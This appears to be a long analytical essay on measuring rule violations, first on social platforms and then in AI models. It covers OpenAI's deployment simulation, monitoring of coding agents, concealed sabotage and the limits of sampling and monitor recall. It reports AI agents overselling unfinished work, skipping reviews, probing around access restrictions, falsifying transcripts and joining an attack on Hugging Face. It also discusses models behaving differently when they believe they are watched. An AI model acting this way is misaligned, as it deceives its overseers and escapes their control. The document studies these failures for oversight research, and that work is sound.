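Facebook's prevalence figure for bullying was 0.07–0.08% of views in early 2025. At 0.08%, someone with 550 views a week (about the rate implied by the Australian calculation) has a 36% chance of seeing bullying that week if violations are evenly spread. A third of users could therefore report bullying in a survey even though prevalence is below 0.1%. If the hundredfold gap is between a share of people and a share of views, the difference in units may explain much of it.

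The difference in units doesn't explain the whole gap between the two figures. A survey also covers private messages, where many unwanted advances arrive, and conduct that hurts people without breaking a rule. Survey answers are less consistent than a trained reviewer's judgments, because people forget, misdate events and define bullying differently. To judge teenagers' safety, though, I would put more weight on the 13% than on any prevalence figure, because much of the harm occurs in private messages, which the prevalence sample excludes.

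Survey results also depend on who answers. 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy* reports a survey in which 66% of respondents had seen harmful content on Meta's platforms and more than 90% were concerned about it increasing. People who have seen hate speech have more reason to fill in a survey about it, so these percentages describe users in general only if the researchers chose the respondents at random.

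### Searching for harmful content

Outsiders can't sample a platform's views, but they can search its content. TrustLab, a company that measured disinformation for the European Union's Code of Practice, hires people to search for sensitive topics and calculates what it calls discoverability, the share of the top five results that are harmful.

TrustLab paid the University of Michigan to assess the method, and the university kept the right to publish the assessment. In *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content*, Resnick, Wu and Park (2023) identified three main threats to the method's validity.

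The choice of searches can greatly affect the result. TrustLab has no access to search logs, so it can't draw a random sample of what users look for. Changing the topics over time can also bias the metric. If testers add a topic whenever it returns a lot of harmful results, they will tend to add it near its peak, and the metric will then fall even if the platform does nothing. Resnick and colleagues suggest choosing topics by popularity and adjusting the calculation when the list changes, as stock market indices do when one company replaces another.

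The testers' accounts also have little history, so personalisation may give them different results from ordinary users. Running the same searches from accounts with different histories would show how much personalisation changes the results.

The last threat is labelling error. If raters recognise 70% of harmful results and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, a set of results that is half harmful will appear 40% harmful. Correcting for the raters' error rates would restore the 50%, but Resnick and colleagues point out that this assumes each result really is either harmful or not. If harm is a matter of judgement, the uncorrected 40% correctly measures how often a rater would call a result harmful.

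A platform could also remove harmful results only from the searches it expects testers to run. Discoverability is useful for estimating what people who search for a topic are likely to see. It can't confirm or refute a prevalence figure, because a platform could return harmful results for a fifth of sensitive searches even if only 0.02% of all views were of violating content.

### Scam advertising and reviewers who see a different page

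In March 2026, Meta announced that it had removed over 159 million scam ads in the previous year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The first figure is an enforcement count and the second is a proactive rate, so neither measures how many scam ads people saw.

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (2025) that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Another internal document estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected scammers below that threshold.

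Stone objected that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. The objection is plausible, since false positives inflate any estimate of something uncommon. But even if half of the revenue came from legitimate advertisers, the other half would still be $8 billion. The share of revenue may also exceed the share of views, because suspected scammers paid more per ad. Meta could resolve the dispute by publishing the results of a random sample of ad views, with the reviewers' error rates.

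Even that sample would fail if the reviewers didn't see what users saw. Some advertisers use cloaking to hide scams from reviewers. Their ads link to a server they control, which checks each visitor's IP address, location and device. It shows a harmless page to visitors who look like reviewers or automated checkers, and the scam to everyone else. In 2020, Facebook sued a man whose company, LeadCloak, allegedly sold cloaking software.

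A cloaked ad shows reviewers a harmless page, so a reviewer who labels it harmless has judged that page correctly. Second reviews, expert labels and larger samples won't help, because reviewers will still see the harmless page. Suppose that 1% of ad views lead to scams, 60% of those scams are cloaked, and reviewers recognise 90% of the rest. The measured rate is 1% × 40% × 90%, or 0.36%. If the platform tests its reviewers only on scams it has already exposed, it will conclude that they catch 90% of all scams and correct the estimate only to 0.4%.

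To label these ads properly, the platform has to obtain the page the user received. It can record the page on the user's device when the user clicks the ad, or visit the ad's link from connections the advertiser can't distinguish from a customer's. It can also compare its labels with evidence the advertiser doesn't control, such as banks' records of which ads preceded a fraudulent payment.

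## Measuring how often deployed AI models misbehave

An AI developer can measure misbehaviour much as a platform measures prevalence. The table shows how the parts of the procedure correspond.

| | Online platform | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | A view of a post or video | A single reply (a "completion"), a whole session or a task |
| **Population** | Views on the parts of the platform it samples | Chats from users who allow it, or the sessions of its own staff |
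| **Policy** | Published rules for users | A list of misbehaviours, with grading instructions for each |
| **Reviewer** | Trained people, increasingly a language model | A language model, with people checking some of its flags |
| **Reported figure** | Share of views that broke a rule | Share of replies or sessions that the reviewer flagged |

A developer can also give a new model last month's conversations and see how it would have replied, whereas a platform can't rerun last month with different users.

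### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI uses this method, which it calls deployment simulation, to forecast how often a model will misbehave once people are using it. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Pick user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
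3. Run an automated audit that searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a language model grade every reply for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content or conduct towards users that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment. Most of the others are forms of deception, in which a model leads a person to believe something that the model's own evidence contradicts. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which could read the model's written reasoning as well as its reply when checking for deception.

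The study covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, the newest of the four. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so its rates describe ordinary chat.

The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000. The last column gives the rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

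| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | After release | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not done | 281 | 259 | 256 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 339 | 247 | 244 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 198 | 207 | 65 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 23 | 18 | 45 |
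| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35 | 11 |

Some deception is common enough to measure easily. The grader flagged about 1 reply in 310 for stating something that the model's reasoning said was untrue. (The rows can't be added up, because one reply can fall under several of them.)

### How good the forecasts were

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator 21 times as often as the simulation had predicted.

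Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and a forecaster who knew only which ones would also do well.

A harder test is whether the simulation beats the naive forecast that every rate will stay where it was with the previous model. OpenAI registered a prediction that it would, but the results did not support that prediction. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse overall. A forecast scores worse the lower the probability it gave to the observed counts. The simulation's biggest gain over the naive forecast was on misstated tool results, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. Its biggest loss was on false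 statements of fact, where it predicted a steep fall but the rate rose.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the naive forecast for eight. But this comparison favours the simulation, because the naive forecast is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11 cases.

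The comparison with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave ("challenging prompts"), is more informative. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Testing a model on hard cases can show how it performs on them, but is a poor guide to how often it will fail in ordinary use, for the same reason that a platform can't estimate prevalence from the posts its classifier scored as most suspicious.

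OpenAI filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release. It revised them after the release, in April 2026, once it had made the simulation more realistic. The revised forecasts were still blind because no one on the team had looked at the outcomes yet.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to find out where the errors came from. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one didn't, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that serves real users. They say they have since fixed this difference.

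OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-5.5, replaying recent GPT-5.4 conversations. In the system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, OpenAI warns that the estimates reflect one point in time and that usage changes over time.

### Finding a new kind of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for a model using the browser as a calculator, first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI says it was the only significant new kind of misalignment it knows of in ChatGPT conversations during the period it studied.

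Nobody had been looking for the behaviour, so it makes a good test of the audit. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's deployment, the audit found the behaviour, which suggests that OpenAI could have caught it before release. They call this limited evidence because it is a single case and the behaviour is relatively common.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. If the behaviour had been new in that model, a replay of 200,000 conversations would have contained three or four cases instead of about 70, and OpenAI assumed its audit would need ten to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. An unrealistic simulation can therefore cause an audit to miss a fairly common behaviour that it would otherwise have found.

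The size of a sample limits how rare a behaviour it can detect. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour occurs once in 200,000 replies on average, a random sample of 200,000 has only a 63% chance of containing at least one case. By the rule of three, the behaviour would have to occur about once in 67,000 replies for that chance to reach 95%.

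### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer in testing than it is in use. Platforms have a similar problem with advertisers who show reviewers a harmless page and users a different one, but in AI testing the model itself might respond differently to reviewers.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 many transcripts of its own activity and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests, including public coding and mathematics benchmarks. The model seemed to rely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

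The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for passages about how people were overseeing it. They found such passages in 0.12% of real replies and 0.08% of simulated ones. In the conventional tests, the figure ranged from 0.8% to 76%.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 responded to the simulation much as it responded to real use. A more capable model might respond differently, particularly if the simulation has to imitate more than a chat.

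Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and a single task can involve hundreds of these tool calls. Giving an unreleased model real access to these tools could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, starting from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

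To check the realism, the researchers showed a language model judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With all of these, the judge picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, its misbehaviour rates roughly matched the real ones. In the same simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

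### The same method with public conversations

Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's measurement because they don't have ChatGPT's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outside researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for agreeing to publication. They used five OpenAI models to generate new replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared how often these replies were flagged with how often replies were flagged in real use.

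The public conversations were a rough but useful substitute. For the three newest models, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in WildChat at a rate close to its real one, although the original conversations predate the behaviour.

Some forecasts had much larger errors than the average. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so an outsider who measured 0.01% could say only that the real rate was probably between about 0.001% and 0.11%. The forecasts were worst for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, where the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so they provide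 little information about agents.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which can't share private chats with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings of these 11 models agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

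Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the rankings from Petri and ordinary chats may agree because both depend mostly on common failures such as making things up. Two measures can rank models identically and still both miss a rare and dangerous behaviour, so the agreement doesn't establish that ordinary chats reveal how models behave when the stakes are high. The judge, an OpenAI model, may also have favoured OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that was an OpenAI model too.

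### Monitoring nearly every session

A developer can avoid sampling error by having a monitor read every session. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it does this for the coding agents its employees use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads each session within 30 minutes of it ending. It reads the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls, gives suspicious sessions a category and a severity, and sends them to people for review.

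None of the tens of millions of real sessions reached the highest severity. OpenAI also said it had not detected any real case of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines its assigned work while appearing to do it. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, or about 1 in 30,000 if there were 30 million sessions in total. The rate of genuine misbehaviour must be lower, because many alerts came from employees deliberately trying to provoke the agents.

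The real cases mostly involved agents that tried too hard to finish a task. One agent denied access to something tried several ways around the restriction before it complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent. For this purpose, the monitor only has to find examples, whatever share of all cases they represent.

The monitor covers more than 99.9% of this traffic. The rest comes mainly from unusual or local setups, so it isn't a random sample. If it amounted to 30,000 sessions and 1% of them contained serious misbehaviour, the monitor would have missed all 300 cases.

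The record also covers only employees' coding sessions, and a clean record in one use of a model doesn't show that the model behaves well in another. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

Coverage is almost complete, so the main uncertainty is the monitor's recall. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, and it made no mistakes in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, which suggests that its recall is high. But employees report what they notice, which is likely to be the more obvious misbehaviour, and OpenAI said the sabotage test was in several respects easier than real use. According to Tarre, the company acknowledged that it can't yet confidently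 measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic. The absence of top-severity alerts is therefore reassuring about misbehaviour the monitor can recognise, but it doesn't provide a numerical upper limit on misbehaviour it can't recognise.

Anthropic also monitors internal use of its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that this monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task. The monitoring found no malicious actions, evasion of oversight or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

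Anthropic gave the same figure, fewer than 0.01%, for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. This doesn't show that the two models are equally well behaved, because "fewer than 0.01%" could mean 0.009% for one and 0.0001% for the other. The lists of behaviours also differ, since the later one includes starting helper agents with their permission checks turned off.

### A study of 8,600 coding sessions

The most detailed independent figures come from a research group that examined about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some were the group's own, and others came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions between coding agents and open-source developers.

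The group measured two behaviours, overselling work and evading monitoring. It counted an agent as overselling if its statements would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete, or better checked, than the evidence in the session showed, and as evading monitoring if it weakened or skipped a review of its work without the user's permission. The group classed a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed signs of bad intent, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

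Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of evading monitoring and 1.8% a severe case of overselling. Agents often reasoned that skipping a check was practical, especially when they considered a change minor.

The reviewer was a language model, Claude Opus 5, working from long written instructions. The researchers developed and checked those instructions in several rounds:

- They ran the judge on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read some of those it had flagged as severe and rewrote the instructions where they disagreed.
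- They compared its labels with a small set that people had labelled by hand.
- They had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case against each severe flag and decide whether to overturn it. They then read the cases where the two models disagreed.

Most of this work went into removing false positives, which makes sense for a behaviour found in only 2% of sessions. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless sessions, those errors would make up about a quarter of the measured rate.

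The study did not estimate the judge's recall. A random set of 100 sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each kind, too few for an estimate. The researchers also told the judge to call a case severe only on strong evidence from the transcript. They found lies of omission particularly hard to spot, because the judge has to check the whole session for something missing. The true rates may therefore be higher than 2%, though the study can't show by how much.

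The sampling uncertainty is larger than the number of sessions suggests. With 8,600 independent sessions, the 95% margin around 1.9% would be about 0.3 percentage points. But a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of evading monitoring, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules that agents could break. Without that user, the rate would have been close to 1%.

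The rate also depends on which sessions are counted. Many coding sessions involve no review, so the agent has nothing to evade. If half of the sessions had some kind of review, the rate among those would be 3.8%. That figure is more useful than the average over all sessions to someone deciding whether to rely on automated checks.

The sessions come from people who work in public and from one research group, so they are not a probability sample of everything coding agents do. Different models also handled different tasks, and the researchers warn against using the results to compare the models.

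### Comparing the published rates

The misbehavior rates for coding agents in open-source projects (1.9%) and for Claude inside Anthropic (0.01%) are not directly comparable, because one is a share of sessions and the other a share of completions.

*SWE-chat* describes an early version of its dataset with 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 calls per session. If Anthropic's sessions are similar, each tool call takes one completion and no session contains more than one flagged completion, a rate of 0.01% of completions would be about 0.6% of sessions. Converting the units alone would reduce the gap from a factor of 190 to about three. If the flagged completions came in clusters, as violations often do, the share of sessions would be lower and the gap wider.

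Different definitions could explain much of the remaining difference. The independent study counted skipped code checks as evading monitoring. Anthropic reported attempts to get around safety classifiers but no evasion of oversight, so it must define evasion of oversight more narrowly. A developer could change its reported rate by moving a behaviour from one category to another, without changing its model, just as a platform can by rewriting its hate speech rule.

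A proper comparison of two companies' models would give both models the same tasks and have the same reviewer label the results under the same rules. The WildChat comparison does this for short chats. According to the coding study, doing the same for coding agents would require environments in which different models can replay the same work.

### From flagged rates to prevalence

Nearly all of these figures are flagged rates. They give the share of replies or sessions that a monitor or judge marked, with no correction for what it missed. To turn a flagged rate into a prevalence, one multiplies it by the monitor's precision and divides by its recall. If every flag is right, precision is 1 and only recall matters. For a flagged rate of 0.01%, the results are:

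| Monitor recall | Prevalence | Violations missed for every 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.011% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.02% | 100 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 900 |

The same published figure is therefore compatible with prevalences that differ by a factor of nine, and with even higher ones if recall is below 10%. If half of the flags were false, every prevalence in the table would halve. A developer can remove false flags by having people check them, as OpenAI does with suspicious sessions, but checking flags doesn't reveal the violations that were never flagged.

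Checking a forecast against real use doesn't solve the problem either, because OpenAI runs the same graders before and after a release. If they miss a type of misbehaviour in the simulation, they will probably miss it in real conversations too. Suppose the grader detects only 20% of the replies in which GPT-5.4 presents uncertain information as certain. The flagged rate after release was 247 per 100,000, so the true rate would be about 1,230. A forecast of 247 would match the flagged rate exactly but be only a fifth of the true rate. Williams and colleagues accordingly describe their rates as the output of a fixed measurement procedure that may be imperfect.

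Like platform reviewers, a monitor can have a high average recall but hardly ever recognise some kinds of misbehaviour. It might catch nearly every clumsy attempt to get around a network restriction but very few misleading summaries. A developer therefore needs a separate recall estimate for each kind of misbehaviour, because the average can't show how many violations the monitor misses when a model disguises them as harmless.

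For deception, recall depends heavily on access to the model's written reasoning, because it is often impossible to tell from the reply alone whether the model stated something it believed to be false. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their judge, the average forecasting error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Outside researchers usually don't have access to this reasoning.

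Developers can read models' reasoning for now, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to obscure their intentions. The flagged rate would then fall even if the model deceived people as often as before, and the developer couldn't tell from the rate alone that its monitor was missing more deception.

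## Why sampling alone cannot bound concealed sabotage or deception

If an AI model skips a code check, a reviewer can usually see that in the transcript. Sabotage is harder to spot because the model also makes its work look honest. A random sample will contain sabotaged sessions in about the same proportion as the full set of sessions, but the reviewer may label every one of them harmless.

### Splitting prevalence in two

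A concealed violation is one arranged so that a reviewer who inspects it is likely to judge it harmless. All other violations are visible. Prevalence is the sum of the two kinds, and the reviewer has a separate sensitivity (r) for each. The chance that a randomly drawn transcript is a violation and gets a flag is therefore

r(visible) × p(visible) + r(concealed) × p(concealed)

where p is the prevalence of each kind. The argument against relying on a clean sample then goes as follows:

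1. A developer draws n transcripts at random and the reviewer flags none. By the rule of three, the sum above is at most about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence.
2. Neither term can be negative, so r(concealed) × p(concealed) is also at most 3 ÷ n.
3. Dividing by the sensitivity gives an upper limit on concealed violations of 3 ÷ n ÷ r(concealed).
4. The sample contains no information about r(concealed). There may be no flags because concealed violations are rare, or because the reviewer never recognises them.
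5. If r(concealed) could be as low as 3 ÷ n, the upper limit is 100%, which is no limit at all.

The table shows the limit on concealed violations for two clean samples.

| r(concealed) | 30,000 transcripts | 3 million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | no limit | 1 in 100 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

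A larger sample helps if the developer knows that r(concealed) is above some minimum greater than zero. If the developer can't rule out that r(concealed) is zero, no sample is large enough to bound the amount of concealed sabotage or deception.

An average sensitivity hides how rarely a reviewer catches concealed violations. Suppose a developer tests its reviewer on 95 visible violations and 5 concealed ones, and the reviewer's true sensitivity is 0.95 for visible violations and 0.02 for concealed ones. The average is about 0.9. If the reviewer then finds no violations in a sample of 30,000, using that average would give an upper limit of 1 in 9,000 on the violation rate, but the correct limit for concealed violations is 1 in 200.

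The same distinction applies to deception. A reviewer can use the log to check a model's claim that tests passed, but can't check a claim when the only evidence against it is in reasoning the model didn't write down.

Models, like people, make mistakes when they hide things, so r(concealed) is probably not exactly zero. But the developer needs a number, which has to come from outside the sample, for example from planting violations and counting how many the reviewer finds.

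### How many known flaws reviewers find

Studies of code review give some idea of how sensitive human reviewers are, because researchers can plant a flaw and see who notices it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 professional developers to review short programs containing 48 planted flaws in total. Working alone, the developers found a median of 50% of the flaws in a program. Developers who started from a review by ChatGPT also found a median of 50%, and they mostly commented on the lines that ChatGPT had pointed out. (That was GPT-4, and current models are much better at reviewing code.)

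The developers' confidence was a poor indicator of what they had missed. Those who worked alone rated their confidence 3.5 out of 5 on average. A third group, which received a list of every planted flaw and usually reported all of them, averaged only 3.8.

Sensitivity also depends heavily on the flaw and on what reviewers expect to find. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave each of 146 participants code with one of two security flaws. The flaws had the same underlying cause, but only one matched a well-known textbook pattern. Participants who missed their flaw were then told that the code contained one and got a second chance to find it. *Less is More* (2022) planted two other flaws and compared reviewers with and without instructions to look for security problems.

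| Planted flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, textbook flaw | 65% | 81% |
| Braz and colleagues, less familiar flaw | 21% | 32% |
| *Less is More*, first flaw | 3% | 46% |
| *Less is More*, second flaw | 21% | 62% |

(For Braz and colleagues, the last column includes people who found the flaw before the warning. Their text gives 18% for the less familiar flaw, but 14 of 66 participants is 21%.)

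Human sensitivity ranged from 3% to 81% across these flaws, and one participant called the flaw in the last row "very obvious". The participants were reviewing unfamiliar code for a study, and people responsible for the code might do better. But these flaws were ordinary mistakes, not designed to get past a reviewer looking for sabotage.

There is less evidence on deliberate sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that AI-assisted human auditors rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one only 59% of the time (an AUROC of 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5). The best AI models did so about 74% of the time.

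### What a weak reviewer can measure

A very large sample might compensate for a reviewer who is only slightly better than chance, since each review still provides some information. Suppose a reviewer flags 55% of sabotaged transcripts and 35% of honest ones. The reviewer will flag 35% of all transcripts if none are sabotaged, and 35.2% if 1% are sabotaged (0.01 × 55% + 0.99 × 35%).

To tell these apart, the developer needs a 95% margin of error no larger than the difference of 0.2 percentage points:

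n = 1.96² × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 220,000

At an hour per review, that would keep about 120 people busy for a year. Even then, the developer would detect a true prevalence of 1% only about half the time, and would need about 450,000 reviews to detect it four times out of five. The required number grows with the square of the rarity, so telling a prevalence of 0.1% from zero would take about 22 million reviews.

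All of this assumes the developer knows both of the reviewer's rates exactly. If the false positive rate were really 35.2%, an honest model would look just like one that sabotaged 1% of its work. Measuring that rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take another 220,000 reviews, and the developer would need some way to know that the transcripts reviewed were honest.

Following up the flags wouldn't fix the estimate. At 1% prevalence, only 1 flag in 64 would be correct, and finding the correct ones would require a better way of recognising sabotage than the reviewer had. If the reviewer flagged only unmistakable cases, there would be far fewer false positives, but r(concealed) would again be small and unknown.

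The transcript itself may also be wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the July attack on Hugging Face, found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the falsification METR saw was on a small scale. But a reviewer who reads a falsified transcript correctly can still miss a violation, just as a platform reviewer can when a scammer shows them a harmless page.

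### Harm spread over many transcripts

Even if the developer had a reviewer with a known, high sensitivity, the limit would apply only to harm that a reviewer can recognise in a single transcript.

Suppose a harmful outcome depends on ten sessions, each of which looks harmless by itself. If the developer reviews a random 1% of sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least two of the ten is about 0.4%. Reviewing every session separately would also miss the harm, because the reviewer would judge all ten harmless.

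The developer can use a larger unit, such as all the sessions on one project, but it then has far fewer units. If 30,000 sessions belong to 300 projects, a clean result limits violations to 1 in 100 projects, rather than 1 in 10,000 sessions. The reviewer also has to follow a hundred sessions at once, which probably lowers sensitivity. The developer also has to guess the right grouping in advance, since harm can be spread across projects too.

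Platforms have a milder version of this problem with coordinated campaigns, in which each post may follow the rules. They investigate networks of accounts to find these campaigns, because a random sample of posts is unlikely to reveal the links between accounts.

### Copies of one model

Users of a platform mostly decide for themselves what to post. But copies of an AI model share the same weights (the numbers set by training), so a situation that leads one copy to misbehave may lead thousands of others to do the same.

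Sampled sessions are not independent if a model misbehaves only under a condition that arises on certain days. Suppose the condition arises on one day in 200, and a fifth of all sessions on such a day contain a violation. The long-run violation rate is 0.1%, but there is a 64% chance that a given quarter contains no such day, in which case a sample from that quarter will be clean whatever its size. A developer that reviews 30,000 sessions from the quarter has still observed only 90 days. Even with a perfect reviewer, a clean sample shows only that the condition arises on at most about one day in 30, at 95% confidence.

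It also changes what a low rate means in practice. If 700 independent violations are scattered over a year, the developer can respond to the first few and perhaps prevent the rest, which it can't do if they all happen in one weekend. According to METR, the roughly 700 agents that joined the July attack on Hugging Face came from a group of about 1,200 that were communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

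Sampling at the right time would very likely have found that attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, a random sample of 150 transcripts would have had a 97% chance of including at least one participant. But a sample from May, however large, would have contained no evidence of the attack.

One advantage of shared weights is that when the developer catches a violation, it has good reason to suspect that other copies of the model would do the same under the same conditions, and it can test whether they do. A platform learns much less about its other users from catching one spammer.

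### Past rates and more capable models

Applying last quarter's limit to this quarter is particularly risky for AI models, because developers replace them every few months and the new ones can do more.

Misbehaviour rates can change sharply even during the development of one model. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) compared a version of o3 from late in one stage of its training with the released version. The share of samples with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in one test scenario and rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in another. These scenarios were meant to provoke misbehaviour, so the percentages aren't estimates of prevalence, but they show that a rate measured on one version can be badly wrong for the next.

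A low rate of past incidents may also reflect a lack of ability. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside four large developers could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The absence of serious incidents in March is therefore weak evidence about how more capable models will behave.

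If models get better at concealment, r(concealed) will fall, and a developer that keeps using last year's sensitivity will report a limit that is too low.

### Behaviour that depends on being watched

Sampling can measure how a model behaves in logged sessions. The results apply to other sessions only if the model behaves the same way in them.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied metagaming, their term for a model's reasoning about how people might reward, grade or monitor it, beyond anything the task mentions. During one stage of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. They point out that if a model behaved well mainly because it believed someone was monitoring it, it would behave well only when it believed that.

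Suppose a model expects no monitoring in 1% of its sessions, and breaks the rules in 5% of those sessions but never in the rest. The overall prevalence of violations is then 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 sessions. If the developer's logs cover only the 99% of sessions where the model expects monitoring, no sample from them will contain a violation.

Drawing sessions at random from the logs gives some protection, and more than a test the model might recognise, because the model can't know in advance which sessions a reviewer will read. But this works only if the logs are complete, and a model may correctly identify a gap in them.

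There is little sign of this behaviour in ordinary use so far. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The model showed no awareness of the actual deployment environment in any confirmed case. These figures count only metagaming that the models wrote down. In one test, written metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between training and release. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or stopped writing it down.

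Developers may also be selecting for models that misbehave only when unwatched. They turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and use those tests to improve the next model, but the misbehaviour they didn't catch remains.

### Monitors that share the model's blind spots

Extra monitors, like extra human reviewers, help only if they make different mistakes. Five monitors that each miss half of all concealed violations will together miss about 3% if their mistakes are independent, but half if they all miss the same ones.

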